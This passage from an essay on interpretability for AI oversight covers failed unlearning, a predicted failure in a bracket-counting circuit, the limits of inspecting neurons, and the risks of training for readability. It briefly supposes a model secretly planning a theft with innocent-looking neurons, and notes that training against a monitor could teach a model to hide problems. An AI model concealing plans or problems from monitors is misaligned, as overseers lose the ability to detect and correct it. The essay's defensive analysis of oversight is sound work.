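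Other researchers have found the same problem without looking inside models. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), from Microsoft Research, reports that information that seemed to be gone came back when researchers changed the questions. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that information was recovered in up to 84.3 percent of tests. In 2024, Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning should have erased. Accuracy on other facts, which the models could not have inferred from the retraining facts, returned to 88 percent of its original level. Such tests can reveal that knowledge remains, but readings from inside the model also help identify what is blocking it.

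Readable neurons in ordinary models help people check whether unlearning has worked, but they don't make knowledge easier to remove. Easier removal requires storing the knowledge in a part of the model that a developer can switch off, as gradient routing does.

### Predicting a failure from a circuit

To rule a behavior out, an overseer has to know what a model will do with inputs that nobody has tried. The hope of anticipating problems in this way was, as testingthewaters recalls, one of the original reasons for studying the internal workings of language models. Gao and colleagues managed it on a small scale with the bracket-counting model mentioned earlier. The task was to close a flat Python list with one bracket and a nested list with two. The circuit has seven nodes and four connections, and it works in three steps:

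1. Each opening bracket activates several channels of the residual stream, which act as bracket detectors.
2. An attention head adds up these signals and averages the result over all the tokens so far. It writes the average to another channel, where a higher value stands for a more deeply nested list.
3. A second attention head acts as a threshold. It promotes two closing brackets only if the average is high enough.

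Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.15. With these illustrative numbers, the circuit would give the following answers.

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens so far | Average | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket (right) |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets (right) |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | One bracket (wrong) |
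| Flat list after a stray opening bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of error, and they confirmed the one on longer lists in the full model and in ordinary dense models, as well as in the pruned circuit. The confirmed prediction is better evidence of understanding than a plausible description, because it could easily have been wrong.

In this case, sparse connections were more useful than selective units. The researchers expected the model to have trouble with long lists because they had followed its connections and knew that it takes an average. Someone who had only labeled the channel "list depth" would have had no reason to expect this. The prediction did not depend on having one unit for each concept, since that one channel represents every depth of nesting, with a stronger signal for a deeper list.

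Dense models made the same error, which suggests that they also take some kind of average, but another mechanism could fail on long lists too. It also took about a day of a researcher's time to interpret each of the three circuits by hand, and Gao and colleagues had chosen those circuits because they looked simple.

### Why a list of parts can't rule out a plan

Most dangerous behaviors are far more complicated than closing a list. Someone who spent one minute on each neuron in Qwen3-8B would need about 7,400 hours, or more than three and a half years of full-time work. inneratom-ai also found that the number of neurons that affect each prediction tends to grow with model size. AI agents can read descriptions much faster, but then people have to check the agents.

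Examining a random sample of neurons is not enough to rule out dangerous ones. If an overseer examines 1,000 randomly chosen neurons and none looks dangerous, they can conclude with 95 percent confidence that no more than about 0.3 percent of all the neurons are dangerous. In Qwen3-8B, that could still be about 1,300 neurons. Yet in Llama 3.1 8B, six neurons were enough to control which kind of word follows "an".

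A harmful plan may not involve any neuron that looks dangerous. A model that was planning a theft might use its neurons for passwords, bank transfers and keeping secrets, and the same neurons might be active while it summarized a news story about fraud. The two cases would differ in how the model combined those neurons. An overseer would therefore have to consider combinations, and Qwen3-8B has about 98 billion possible pairs of neurons, before counting larger groups.

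An overseer who relies on descriptions of neurons could also overlook an effect that many weak activations produce together. Tigges and colleagues found that descriptions are most precise when a neuron is strongly active, but a thousand neurons that each add 0.01 in the same direction have as much effect as one neuron that adds 10.

Ablation can also give false reassurance. The search for safety neurons described earlier, from *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, has to run in several rounds because backup neurons may take over when others are switched off. More generally, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that when several pathways can each produce a behavior, researchers can find several incompatible explanations that all pass the same tests.

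Readable neurons are more useful for detecting a harmful plan than for ruling one out. A single clear sign may justify stopping a model, but an overseer who finds no sign must know that the search was complete before ruling out a plan. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

### Can readability survive as a training target?

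Developers could try to close some of these gaps by rewarding a model for being readable. But training can only reward something measurable, and a network can score well on a measure of locality without being any easier to understand. Gao and colleagues used the number of connections in a circuit as their main measure, but they call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", so they also examined some circuits by hand.

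The proxy can fail when a network packs two values into one unit. Suppose one unit holds a digit *a* and another holds a digit *b*. A network could replace them with a single unit that holds 10*a* + *b*, so that 47 stands for *a* = 4 and *b* = 7. The circuit would then have fewer units, but each value would be harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues note a similar danger in their own analysis. They sometimes merged parts of a circuit that seemed redundant, which can hide superposition.

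SoLU is an example of a constraint that made many neurons readable while other features probably remained hidden. Cammarata advises against directly optimizing any single score for how "clean" a network is, partly because the score depends on the choices of threshold and definition described earlier. The measuring tool can also be wrong. One neuron for the *Titanic* was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", but the tool used only the preceding text, so the neuron seemed to have unrelated functions. Training on that tool's score would have penalized a sensible neuron.

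A score that is informative about ordinary models can become misleading once developers select or train for it. Suppose a score is the sum of a network's true readability and an independent error, both normally distributed with equal variance. If developers pick a network for its unusually high score, on average half of the excess over the mean score will be error. Training for the score could be worse, because it might increase only the error. Similarly, training a model to satisfy a monitor could teach it to hide a problem instead of removing it.

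Readability that arises as a side effect avoids much of this difficulty. Cammarata's image networks became readable through changes that designers made to help deep layers learn better. The explanations from natural language autoencoders also became more informative during training, though training rewarded only the reconstruction of activations. If developers train for readability, they should judge the result by something they did not train on. One good test would be whether people can use a circuit to predict new failures, as Gao and colleagues did.

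### Reading ordinary models or building special ones

For detection, steering and audits, it currently makes more sense to read ordinary models. Nearly all the encouraging results here come from such models, and overseers need to check the models that people use. Reading an ordinary model's neurons also doesn't make it less capable. When labels are available, a probe will often be the better detector, and overseers can use neurons to help explain what the probe has found or decide what to look for next.

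Special training is more useful when a developer needs to remove knowledge or trace a mechanism completely. Gradient routing can already help remove knowledge with little overhead. To trace mechanisms, researchers can use small weight-sparse models to form hypotheses about ordinary models, which they then need to test on the ordinary models themselves. The bracket error shows that this can work.

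Reading models as they are is also risky, because nobody has ensured they will stay readable. If changes made for reasons other than readability could make Cammarata's image networks easier to read, later changes could make language models harder to read. Developers can watch for this by measuring each new model's readability without using the measurements as a training target.
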